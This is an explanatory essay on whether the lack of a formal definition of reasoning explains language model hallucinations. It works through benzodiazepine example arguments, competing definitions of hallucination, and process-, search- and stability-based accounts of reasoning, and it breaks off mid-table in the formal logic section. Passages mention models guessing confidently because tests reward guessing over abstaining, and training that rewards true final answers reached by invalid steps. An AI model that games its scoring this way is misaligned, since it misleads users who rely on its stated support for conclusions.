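# Does the lack of a formal definition of reasoning leave language model hallucinations unexplained?

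## What reasoning and hallucination mean, and how they are connected

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now use language models for medical advice, legal drafting and mathematical proofs, and much of what the models write for them consists of arguments, in which some statements are offered as grounds for a conclusion. Some of these arguments are good. Others rest on claims that the model made up, or reach conclusions that don't follow from the grounds given, and researchers call many of these failures "hallucinations". Readers can't tell the good arguments from the bad ones by their style. Here are four short arguments about benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes diazepam (Valium) and lorazepam.

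| Argument | Premises | Does the conclusion follow? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every benzodiazepine is unsafe with alcohol. Diazepam is a benzodiazepine. So diazepam is unsafe with alcohol. | True | Yes | True |
| Every benzodiazepine is unsafe with alcohol. Amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine. So amoxicillin is unsafe with alcohol. | The one about amoxicillin is made up (it is an antibiotic) | Yes | False |
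| Every benzodiazepine is unsafe with alcohol. Lorazepam is unsafe with alcohol. So lorazepam is a benzodiazepine. | True | No | True |
| Every benzodiazepine is unsafe with alcohol. Morphine is unsafe with alcohol. So morphine is a benzodiazepine. | True | No | False (it is an opioid) |

### Valid and sound arguments

The statements before the "so" are the premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Only the diazepam argument is sound. The amoxicillin argument is also valid, because if amoxicillin were a benzodiazepine and every benzodiazepine were unsafe with alcohol, the conclusion would have to be true. But the premise that amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine is fabricated, and anyone with a drug reference can quickly discover that without thinking about logic.

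The same reference would not expose the error in the morphine argument, because it would confirm both premises. The error is in the inference, the step of drawing a conclusion because the premises support it. These premises don't support the conclusion, since many drugs besides benzodiazepines are unsafe with alcohol. The lorazepam argument contains the same mistake, but its conclusion is true because lorazepam is a benzodiazepine, so a marker who checks only conclusions will pass it.

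Validity depends on an argument's form, not its subject. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) calls logic "content neutral" in this sense. A quick way to test a suspect argument is to keep the form, swap in another subject, and see whether true premises can lead to a false conclusion. Swapping morphine for lorazepam gives such a case. The test takes some discipline when the conclusion already sounds right, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that language models confuse the two properties. The models had to judge validity in one task and plausibility in another. One item in the validity task was: no trees are evergreens, no trees are pines, so all evergreens are pines. The right answer is "invalid", and the silliness of the first premise doesn't affect it.

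Real arguments usually have more than one step. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) has a definition for these, adapted from logic textbooks. Start with a context $C$, the set of statements given at the outset. Each step is a pair $\langle s_k, i_k \rangle$, where $s_k$ is the set of statements the step uses and $i_k$ is the statement it infers from them. The whole chain is valid if it meets two conditions:

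- every statement in $s_k$ either belongs to $C$ or is the conclusion $i_j$ of an earlier step ($j < k$);
- each $i_k$ logically follows from its $s_k$.

A model that adds "amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine" partway through a chain, when the context contains no such statement, breaks the rule about where statements come from, while the morphine argument breaks the rule about what follows. The definition doesn't require the statements in $C$ to be true, so a chain can satisfy both rules and still be unsound.

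Good reasoning can be inductive or abductive as well as deductive, but only deductive reasoning is meant to be valid. Induction goes from observed cases to further ones: two hundred patients who drank while taking diazepam became drowsy, so the next one probably will. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, goes from evidence to whatever would best account for it: the patient is hard to wake and there is an empty pill packet next to the wine bottle, so she probably took both. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) defines all three and describes only deductive conclusions as certain. Inductive and abductive conclusions go beyond their premises, so they can be false even when the premises are true. The next patient may be unusual, and the woman may have had a stroke. The conclusion of a valid deduction adds nothing that the premises didn't already commit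 one to, so it must be true if they are.

This makes it harder to separate inference from invention. A good inductive argument can have a false conclusion even though nobody made anything up. English speakers also use "so" for all three kinds. Even the lorazepam argument is passable as a hunch, since being unsafe with alcohol is weak evidence that a drug is a benzodiazepine. Before asking whether the premises support the conclusion, a checker has to work out what sort of support the writer was claiming, which ordinary prose often leaves unclear.

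Research on language models has mostly used the word "reasoning" more loosely than this. Huang and Chang describe it as thinking about something "in a logical and systematic way", but concede that there is no clear definition of what it entails for language models. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) compares their several formulations and concludes that the meaning is "not clear at all". "Thinking logically" is close to a synonym for reasoning, and it gives no procedure for deciding whether whatever produced the lorazepam argument was thinking logically.

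### How a model writes an argument

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of the probabilities of its parts:

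$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Neither truth nor validity appears in that formula, and the same loop could produce all four drug arguments. Truth may still play a part, though. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) points out that the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. The formula also doesn't restrict how a model arrives at each probability. One good way to predict the next word of a proof would be to work out what follows from the text so far. The formula doesn't show whether models do anything like this, because that depends on their internal workings.

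In 2022 researchers found that models did better on logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. The text that a model then writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. The model generates these tokens in the same loop as the answer, and they become part of the text on which the answer depends. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being asked. These models began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

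The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes text like the high-scoring attempts more probable. This suits mathematics and programming, where checks are easy to automate (for example, by running the code). If the check covers only the final answer, however, the lorazepam argument earns full marks, just as it would from the marker who looks only at conclusions.

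### What counts as a hallucination

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain would have been correct), and none abstained (declined to answer). Their answers are hallucinations in the now common sense of plausible statements, presented as fact, that are false or unsupported.

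The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something without an outside stimulus. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) justifies borrowing the term on the grounds that hallucinated text seems to be based on something real when it isn't. It gives the standard definition at the time, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That definition suited summarising and translating, where the program works from a source text. A chatbot answering from memory has no source text, so its answers came to be judged against facts about the world instead.

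The two standards can give opposite results. Suppose a leaflet misprints a 10 mg dose as 100 mg. A summary that repeats the 100 mg agrees with its source but conflicts with the world, while a summary that corrects the figure without comment does the reverse. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) handles such cases by requiring people to specify a reference world, the inputs visible to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources before they call anything a hallucination. It then defines hallucination as an error about the reference world that appears in the output. This resolves the leaflet case but helps less with inference, because a reference world can settle whether lorazepam is a benzodiazepine but not whether the premises gave any reason to think so.

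Under the common definition, hallucination and bad reasoning only partly overlap, as the four arguments show. In the amoxicillin argument, one premise is hallucinated, and a correct inference carries the error into the conclusion. The morphine argument ends in a falsehood stated as fact, so it counts as a hallucination, although the model invented none of the premises. In the lorazepam argument, every statement is true, and the only error is using "so" to present the conclusion as following from the premises. Researchers disagree about whether such errors are hallucinations. Some definitions include logical inconsistency, but *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, treats "systematic failures of reasoning" as a different mechanism with similar symptoms and calls it unhelpful to lump them together.

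Reasoning and hallucination are connected because both involve whether a claim is supported. A claim can lack support because a premise is invented or because the inference fails, so a definition of hallucination that includes "has no support" needs some account of what it means to support a conclusion.

Several critics would drop the word "hallucination". The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that a program that perceives nothing cannot misperceive, and that a model's false outputs come from the same process as its true ones. They proposed "bullshit" instead, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Routledge answers that Frankfurt's bullshitter must have an ulterior motive, since otherwise an actor rehearsing lines would count as one. Routledge also argues that models track truth indirectly, as a compass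 needle helps a walker find north by following the magnetic field. The comparison is a good answer to the charge of indifference, but it does not refute the claim that true and false outputs come from the same process, because a needle that points the wrong way near iron is still working as it normally does. Routledge's longer reply, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), adds that the label "bullshit" is counterproductive in education.

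The other candidate is "confabulation", which clinicians use for the false accounts that some patients give, without intending to deceive, to fill a gap in memory. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued for choosing metaphors more carefully in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. The pseudonymous philosopher Hilarius Bookbinder argues in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation* that model errors are too orderly to be bullshit because they connect scattered facts by filling in what lies between them. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that "confabulation" also suggests something exceptional happens when the output is false.

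"Confabulation" has also picked up incompatible technical meanings. The semantic entropy paper uses it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, under identical instructions, sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for errors that survive every rephrasing of the question and every change of sampling settings. It calls an error that some rephrasing or rerun corrects a "semantic illusion", by analogy with people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. Under this definition the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation, because the model sometimes answers correctly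 when rerun.

Kim and colleagues also measured how common the confusion is by reviewing 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

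Using the terms more consistently may not be enough. In *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024), the computational linguist Kees van Deemter argued that the definitions themselves are defective. He examined programs that turn data into prose, which should be an easy case because the source is explicit, and found that the existing classifications of hallucinations and omissions needed rebuilding. He proposed a classification based on logic, but held that all current thinking about the subject still had limitations. Kalai and colleagues cite him on the practical difficulty of responses that make several vague claims at once. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, adds that a yes-or-no label doesn't show how serious an error is. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, while wrongly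 reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not.

Van Deemter's remedy explains hallucination in terms of logic, so it draws on the theory of inference, which work on language models has left vague.

### The question and five views of it

Can anyone define reasoning precisely enough to distinguish an argument whose conclusion follows from one that a model has made up? And is the lack of an agreed definition why some hallucinations remain hard to explain and prevent? For example, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor on one test, but could not explain why.

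Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, think the lack of a definition does real harm, and want to define reasoning by its process, as the exact application of rules, whatever the output looks like. Defenders of formal logic reply that sound inference already has a definition, and that proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, apply it daily. Others doubt that any formal system could capture reasoning, in people or in machines. Still others care more about correct results than about definitions. One of them, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that he finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination by the statistics of training and the way tests reward guessing, without using a definition of reasoning.

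## The view that reasoning needs a definition based on its process

Papers on language models often report that one model reasons better than another without defining reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch's process-based definition is meant to fix this. It is unusually detailed, and competing process-based definitions focus on a different part of the process.

### What the surveys offer

Huang and Chang describe reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic way. They also separate formal reasoning, which follows a set of rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. They observe that papers on language models often use "reasoning" in the informal sense without saying so. Their own focus is "informal deductive reasoning", in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. This combination is odd because deduction gets its guarantee from rules, and it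 isn't clear how a process that relies on intuition could provide the same guarantee. Someone reasoning informally could easily come up with the morphine argument.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2024), Philipp Mondorf and Barbara Plank's survey on evaluating models' reasoning, defines reasoning more briefly as drawing conclusions from available information, usually a set of premises. This leaves out the psychology, but all four drug arguments fit this definition. To exclude the morphine argument, one would have to add the word "correctly" and then explain what it means.

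Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed. A thesis, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), describes a philosophical dictionary that defined reasoning as inferring conclusions, and a well-known complaint from 1990 that "inferring" was itself ill-defined. The proposed solution was to treat an inference as the use of a rule to connect premises to a conclusion. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) argues that no known definition captures human reasoning well, despite the rigour of mathematical logic. It also turns to rules, proposing a general mechanism for chaining steps together that could support many different rules of inference.

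Bertram Højer, in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects that the usual definitions of reasoning don't fit language models because they require logical and systematic thinking. Training adjusts a model to make the text in its training data more probable, and nothing in that objective rewards getting from true premises to true conclusions. On this account, any logic in the output comes from regularities in the data. Højer also says that after researchers described chain-of-thought prompting as eliciting reasoning, people called output reasoning because of its format.

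The point about training shows that nothing guarantees logical behaviour, but models might still learn some. Højer concedes that nobody knows whether models can in principle enforce logical structure, but cites evidence that they can't.

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, are more worried about measurement. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Without a definition of reasoning, nobody can show that a reasoning test measures it, and a rising score might reflect better memory or luckier guessing. They also review the definitions researchers use by default. Merriam-Webster's is circular because it defines reasoning as the use of reason. Some papers in effect equate reasoning with writing a chain of thought, but a transcribed daydream would also be a chain of thought. Others equate it with spending more computing time before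 answering, but a program could do that by stalling.

### The definition

Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, gave their definition its conference form for ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. It describes a system by its state at each step $t$:

$$S_t = \langle B_t, E_t, R_t \rangle$$

$B_t$ is the system's beliefs, meaning the conclusions it has reached so far and any assumptions it started with. $E_t$ is the evidence, which comes from outside the system. $R_t$ is the set of rules in force. "Belief" is a technical term here, so even a stored number can count as a belief. The definition doesn't require understanding or consciousness.

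The rules come in two types. Local rules take beliefs and evidence and return new beliefs. Meta rules take the current rules along with the beliefs and evidence, and return a new set of rules, so a system can learn or discard rules as it goes. One step of reasoning takes in any new evidence and then applies one rule of each type:

$$B_t = r^L(B_{t-1}, E_t), \qquad R_t = r^M(R_{t-1}, B_t, E_t)$$

Both $r^L$ and $r^M$ must already belong to $R_{t-1}$. Either can be an identity rule, which leaves everything as it was.

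In Lawrence and Maasch's definition, a rule selector chooses which rule to apply. They place it outside the reasoning process, along with the stopping rule that ends the run and the trace writer that records what happened. The selector can be a hand-written program, a neural network or a coin toss. They think selection may involve creativity, while execution has to be exact. Separating the two lets them apply one definition to a logic program from the 1970s and to a system in which a neural network proposes steps for a proof assistant to carry out.

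A change of state has process validity if and only if it results from applying a rule in the current set to the contents of the current state. Lawrence and Maasch, who usually call this "validity", require the system to execute each rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes".

Exactness doesn't rule out uncertainty, because a rule can be about probabilities. Take the woman who is hard to wake, with an empty pill packet and a wine bottle beside her. Suppose a doctor starts with a probability of 0.2 that she took both, and thinks an empty packet would turn up 90% of the time if she did and 10% of the time if she didn't. Bayes' rule gives

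$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

Updating from 0.2 to 0.69 has process validity, but moving to 0.8 because it sounds about right does not. If 0.2 was a bad initial guess, 0.69 will be off as well, but the update still has process validity. Process validity therefore covers inductive and abductive steps, which are never deductively valid.

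A step is sound if it has process validity and everything encoded in the beliefs, evidence and rules is also true "with respect to external evaluation". A system could have the rule "if every F is G, and x is G, conclude that x is F", apply it perfectly, and produce the morphine argument with full process validity. The step would still be unsound, because soundness also depends on the rules and this rule is bad. A logician would instead call the argument invalid, so readers who take "valid" in Lawrence and Maasch's papers in the logician's sense will misread them.

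Lawrence and Maasch use the term "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves on the surface like a reasoner but lacks the mechanisms that process validity requires. The term comes from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. They regard a perfect reasoning zombie, which would behave like a real reasoner in every possible situation, as purely theoretical. It would also be harmless, since it would never get anything wrong that the real reasoner gets right. Imperfect zombies, which they think already exist, are the practical problem, because they match a reasoner on the cases somebody tested but behave differently on some others. In their conference slides, Lawrence and Maasch use the phrase "superficial emulation" and don't mention zombies.

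*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) counts more emulation as reasoning. It argues that some reasoning can consist purely of imitating the principles of reasoning, as when people use a shortcut they have learned without understanding why it works, though such reasoning stays brittle and prone to common-sense errors. The two views overlap. A child who divides fractions by inverting and multiplying, with no idea why it works, applies a rule exactly and so is also reasoning by Lawrence and Maasch's standard. They disagree about a system that has learned what the method looks like and applies it only most of the time.

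### A deduction and a next-word predictor

A short deduction illustrates the definition. Its premises are that diazepam is a benzodiazepine, every benzodiazepine is a sedative, and every sedative is unsafe with alcohol. The only working rule adds "x is G" to the beliefs whenever the state contains "every F is G" and "x is F". The rule set never changes, so the meta rule is the identity, and no evidence arrives after the start.

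| Step | Beliefs after the step | Where the new belief came from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the three premises are evidence) | |
| 1 | Diazepam is a sedative | The rule, applied to the first two premises |
| 2 | Diazepam is a sedative; diazepam is unsafe with alcohol | The rule, applied to the third premise and the belief from step 1 |

The stopping rule ends the run once the beliefs include a statement about diazepam and alcohol. Both steps have process validity, and both are sound because the premises are true and the rule is good. If the selector had used an extra step on the identity rule, the run would have been slower but still had process validity.

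Suppose a language model writes out the same argument word for word because its training data is full of warnings about diazepam and alcohol, and the sentence about sedatives played no part in producing the answer. The text is a valid argument, but the model didn't use the rule to reach the conclusion. A reader who has only the text can't tell this run from the one in the table. A definition based on process is therefore hard to apply to a chatbot, because a written chain of thought may not describe the process that produced the answer.

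Lawrence and Maasch's other example is more awkward for them. It is a simple next-word predictor that looks only at the previous word. In the training text, it counts how often each word follows each other word, and it turns the counts into probabilities:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}) = \frac{C(w_{t-1} w_t)}{C(w_{t-1})}$$

The model then outputs the most probable word and repeats the process. The prompt is its evidence, the word it has just produced is its current belief, and its rules are the formula and the instruction to choose the most probable word.

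Suppose the word "a" occurs 100 times in a small medical corpus, followed 40 times by "benzodiazepine", 25 times by "sedative" and less often by any other word. Given the prompt "Morphine is a", the predictor outputs "benzodiazepine", with probability 0.4. The calculation did not use the word "morphine". The resulting sentence, "Morphine is a benzodiazepine", is false, and a chatbot that said it would be hallucinating. Yet the predictor applied every rule exactly, so the step has process validity.

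Lawrence and Maasch accept that the predictor's rules don't take factuality into account, since true statements can be improbable, and that its reasoning would have process validity even if the final text contained misinformation. They describe language models as a more complex version of this predictor. If users need true output, the designer has to add rules that enforce it. A system can therefore satisfy the definition and still hallucinate constantly, so process validity can't distinguish inference from invention.

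A process-based definition could still help explain particular hallucinations. Lawrence and Maasch treat rules as explanations because a rule justifies each step. When a system with a known rule set produces a falsehood, someone can check the trace for the false premise or bad rule. That would be very useful for a system with a few dozen rules about drugs. For the predictor, the full explanation of "Morphine is a benzodiazepine" is that 40 is more than 25. For a large language model, it would be billions of multiplications, and a doctor would learn little from either explanation.

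### Does everything count as reasoning?

The predictor is one case of a general difficulty. A deterministic program moves from each state to the next by fixed instructions. If the instructions count as rules and the contents of memory count as beliefs, every run of every such program has process validity. Lawrence and Maasch include an ordinary hard-coded algorithm among their examples of reasoning. They also discuss a more extreme case, a program that answers "4" to every question and so applies its single rule rigorously. They say this program satisfies the definition "vacuously" and that fitting the definition is "not necessarily meaningful in itself".

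The same argument applies to a language model. Its parameters fix what it computes at each step, and one can describe the random choice of a token as a rule for handling chance. Under these rules, a model that writes the morphine argument has process validity, and no language model is a reasoning zombie. Under the rules of deduction, the same model on the same run lacks process validity. Similarly, the "4" machine gives the right answer to two plus two and has process validity under the rule "output 4", but it is a zombie under the rules of addition. Whether a system is a reasoning zombie is therefore undefined until someone specifies the rules.

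Lawrence and Maasch leave it to the researcher who says that a system reasons to map its parts onto beliefs, evidence and rules, and to explain how it applies the rules exactly. In their checklist, they also ask that the process be "useful" and "nontrivial", beyond the ordinary running of a trained model. These words exclude the "4" machine, but they are about as vague as "logical" and "systematic" were. The objection succeeds if the definition is supposed to separate programs that reason from programs that don't.

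It is a weaker objection to using the definition to make claims testable. Suppose a company says that its model does long addition by carrying digits. If the rules are fixed in advance, one wrong sum counts against that claim. Confirming the claim is harder. Lawrence and Maasch quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing can show that a program has bugs but can't show that it has none. Confirmation requires looking at the mechanism, and a definition doesn't provide the tools for that. Lawrence and Maasch call their definition operational and support this with small Python programs that implement it. The programs show that one can build a system that meets the definition, but not how to find out whether a trained network meets it. Lawrence and Maasch don't try to settle whether today's reasoning models do.

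The demand for exactness is also unclear. The formal definition applies to one step at a time, so a system that adds correctly 99 times and errs once would have 99 good steps and one bad one. The words "not sometimes" suggest that such a system was never applying the rule at all. On this stricter reading, most people have never done long addition, because they sometimes make mistakes. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about people, but the choice between the two readings matters for language models, which are often nearly reliable.

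Lawrence and Maasch reply to two objections. One is that rule-based AI has already been tried. Programs built on hand-written rules dominated early research and disappointed, and Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argued that general methods using more computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Lawrence and Maasch answer that their definition doesn't require people to write the rules. A system can learn them from data, and they cite a 2025 result in which an AI system discovered a reinforcement learning rule that outperformed the ones people had designed. They also point to rule-based systems that clearly work, such as the proof assistant Lean. This answers the historical objection well, but it makes the difficulty about the "4" machine worse, because the more freely learned functions count as rules, the easier it is to count a whole neural network as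 one rule.

The other objection is that if a system keeps getting the right answers, its inner workings don't matter much. Lawrence and Maasch reply "sometimes yes, sometimes no". They accept zombies for some purposes, but good test scores are weak evidence about rare events, deliberate attacks and conditions unlike those of the test, and mistakes in medicine or policing are harmful. That reply is persuasive, but it doesn't support their further claim that any field that needs correct results needs guarantees of process validity because soundness requires it. Soundness does require process validity by definition, but a conclusion can be true without being sound. A model can guess a proof by any means, and if a separate program checks every line, the theorem is just as secure. They could reply that the guesser is then only a rule selector and the checker does the reasoning. Their definition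 permits that, but it also means that the language model itself can be a zombie.

### Reasoning as search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, start from a different part of the process. For them, reasoning is a search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in an answer, by way of intermediate concepts. They get the idea from John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly it has to find others to put between them, and called this reasoning. In their notation, a system starts from an input $x$ and passes through states

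$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \dots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

and it halts at the first $k$ for which a stopping test $H(x, s_k)$ succeeds. What makes this a search is that the system chooses each $f_t$ in the light of the state before it, and that the number of steps also depends on what it finds along the way. The "4" machine doesn't qualify, since it has nothing to choose and always stops at once.

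They distinguish reasoning from two other ways to get a right answer. One is memorising the text. For example, a question asking for the name of the fallacy of arguing from a lack of evidence ("appeal to ignorance") mostly tests whether the model has met the term. The other is relying on associations between words, which they call comprehension. Their example asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and offers "populated areas" as an option. Whether a model reasons or uses one of these methods depends on what it has seen before as well as on the question. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to search for the answer to a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can answer by something like muscle memory.

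The definition has a consequence for how models are built. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many computations in parallel but only a small, fixed number in sequence. A single pass therefore allows a limited number of steps that depend on earlier ones, and this limit doesn't change with the length of the question.

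Suppose each patient record in a jumbled list refers to one other record, and the task is to find where the trail from record 1 leads. Following the references one at a time takes as many steps as the trail has links. A network could use fewer steps by replacing every record's reference, at each layer, with the reference of the record it points to. This would double the reach of each reference with each layer, so three layers would cover 8 links and ten would cover 1,024. But the number of layers is fixed in advance, so for any given network some trails are too long for this method.

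That doesn't rule out a cleverer method. For a formal result, Nwadike and colleagues rely on William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved in 2023 that one pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can. Such a circuit is made of gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on, and its depth doesn't grow with the input. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits solve $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Problems like the trail of records are widely thought to lie outside this class, though nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal published. The same limit applies to some newer designs that seem to carry a running memory from token to token.

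A chain of thought gets around this limit. The model makes another pass through the network for each token it writes, and the text records the intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$ can simulate any computation of $t(n)$ steps. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that evaluators should look at written reasoning and shouldn't cap it at a fixed number of steps, because a cap would bring the limit back.

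These results concern what a network can do on inputs of any length. The drug arguments have only one step each, which a single pass can easily handle, so depth is not the reason when a model gets the morphine argument wrong.

Lawrence and Maasch reject the idea that reasoning is search. They quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who pointed out in 1983 that the same theorem-proving program can be seen as searching, if one is interested in how it finds a path to the theorem, or as reasoning, if one is interested in whether each link in the path holds. In their scheme, choosing the next step and deciding when to stop belong to the selector and the stopping rule, which they put outside reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues build their definition on those two parts. Their search definition leaves open whether each step holds, so it doesn't exclude hallucination either. A model could search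 through intermediate claims that it made up, stop when they seemed to connect, and still meet the definition. Nwadike and colleagues deal with this by asking evaluators to check separately that each step is correct by the standards of its field.

### Measuring stability instead

Højer would replace the question of whether models reason with a more modest measurement of how far a model's next-token probabilities move when a question is reworded without changing its logic. A language model is a Markov kernel, $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, because it turns a context $x$ into probabilities for the next token, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters. If two contexts are logically equivalent, a system that tracked logic would give them the same next-token probabilities.

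The measure of movement is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$d(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_w |p(w) - q(w)|$$

Suppose a model reads the two premises about diazepam and has to say whether diazepam is unsafe with alcohol. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With the premises in the opposite order, it gives 0.7 and 0.3. The distance is

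$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.9 - 0.7| + |0.1 - 0.3|\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2$$

A model unaffected by the order of the premises would score 0. A test that compared only the more likely answers would miss the difference, because both are "yes". Højer calls a model approximately invariant if the distance stays below some small $\epsilon$ for every rewording in a chosen set. The second condition is that whenever $y$ follows from $x$ by a rule such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", conclude "B"), the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. In the example, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.3 for both orderings to meet this condition.

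Unlike process validity, this is easy to measure, and it comes in degrees. It needs only the model's output probabilities. But a model that answers "yes" to everything is its counterpart to the "4" machine. That model has a distance of 0 under any rewording of a yes-or-no question, and it gives high probability to every conclusion, whether or not it follows. Neither condition penalises it for accepting conclusions that don't follow, so the measure would need a third condition to cover them. The second condition also makes sense only where the question has one possible answer, because most sets of premises have many consequences, and they can't all have a probability near 1. Højer proposes testing the measures on small models trained on artificial data, and writes that the measures would only illustrate how stable the model is.

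Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference" because "reasoning" suggests a mind at work and implies that models work logically and systematically, which nobody has shown. In statistics, "inference" means generalising from sample data. In machine learning this amounts to prediction, which models uncontroversially do. Research would then aim to make their predictions more logical and systematic. But "inference" also has an older, logical meaning. The morphine argument counts as inference in the statistical sense even though it fails as a logical inference. Changing the word removes some of the psychological implications but doesn't settle whether an argument's premises support its conclusion.

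### The four drug arguments

The definitions classify the four arguments from the introduction differently. Applying Lawrence and Maasch's definition requires choosing the rules, and the table uses the ordinary rules of deduction.

| Argument | Lawrence and Maasch | Nwadike and colleagues | Højer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diazepam (true premises, conclusion follows) | Process validity if a rule produced the conclusion; then also sound | May or may not involve search; step correct | Should get the same verdict as amoxicillin |
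| Amoxicillin (made-up premise, conclusion follows) | Depends on how the premise got in; unsound either way | May or may not involve search; premise incorrect | Should get the same verdict as diazepam |
| Lorazepam (true conclusion that doesn't follow) | No process validity | May or may not involve search; step incorrect | Should get the same verdict as morphine |
| Morphine (false conclusion that doesn't follow) | No process validity | May or may not involve search; step incorrect | Should get the same verdict as lorazepam |

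Process validity is most useful in the amoxicillin example, where it can distinguish two runs even if their text is identical. If a user told the model that amoxicillin is a benzodiazepine, the claim is evidence, and the model can draw its false conclusion by a valid process. If the model inserted the claim itself partway through, no rule of deduction produced it, and the process is invalid at that step. This is close to the distinction people want between inference and fabrication, but it holds only if the rules are rules of deduction, because inserting the claim would be a correct step under the next-word predictor's rules.

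The morphine argument fits the search definition well, even though it is unsound. It links morphine to benzodiazepines through an intermediate concept, being unsafe with alcohol, which is the pattern Locke described, but the link is too weak to support the conclusion. The diazepam argument is the only sound one of the four, yet it may be the least likely to involve any search, because a model that has read thousands of warnings about diazepam can produce it from memory.

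Højer's measure groups the arguments by logical form. Replacing one drug with another doesn't change the form, so a model asked whether the conclusion follows should answer "yes" with the same probability for lorazepam and morphine. If the probability is 0.8 for lorazepam and 0.2 for morphine, the distance is 0.6, and the model was probably judging whether the conclusion was true. A marker who looks only at conclusions makes the same mistake, and a few queries would reveal it in the model. A model that accepted both arguments with equal confidence would score 0, the best possible score.

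## The view that formal logic already defines sound inference

Judging that a model is wrong to accept the lorazepam and morphine arguments requires a standard for what follows from what, and logicians have had one since the 1930s. Defenders of formal logic conclude that deduction, at least, needs no new definition. They can cite two existing definitions, one based on rules for writing symbols and the other on truth, and a proof that an argument meets one exactly when it meets the other.

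### Rules and truth

A proof calculus has a grammar for formulas, axioms (formulas that can appear on any line of a proof) and rules for getting new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite list of lines ending in the conclusion, where each line is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The standard system, first-order logic, has names, predicates and symbols for words such as "not", "if ... then" ($\to$), "every" ($\forall$) and "some" ($\exists$). Let $B(x)$ stand for "x is a benzodiazepine", $U(x)$ for "x is unsafe with alcohol" and $d$ for diazepam. The diazepam argument then takes four lines.

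| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\forall x\,(B(x) \to U(x))$ | Premise |
| 2 | $B(d)$ | Premise |
| 3 | $B(d) \to U(d)$ | Line 1, with $d$ in place of $x$ |
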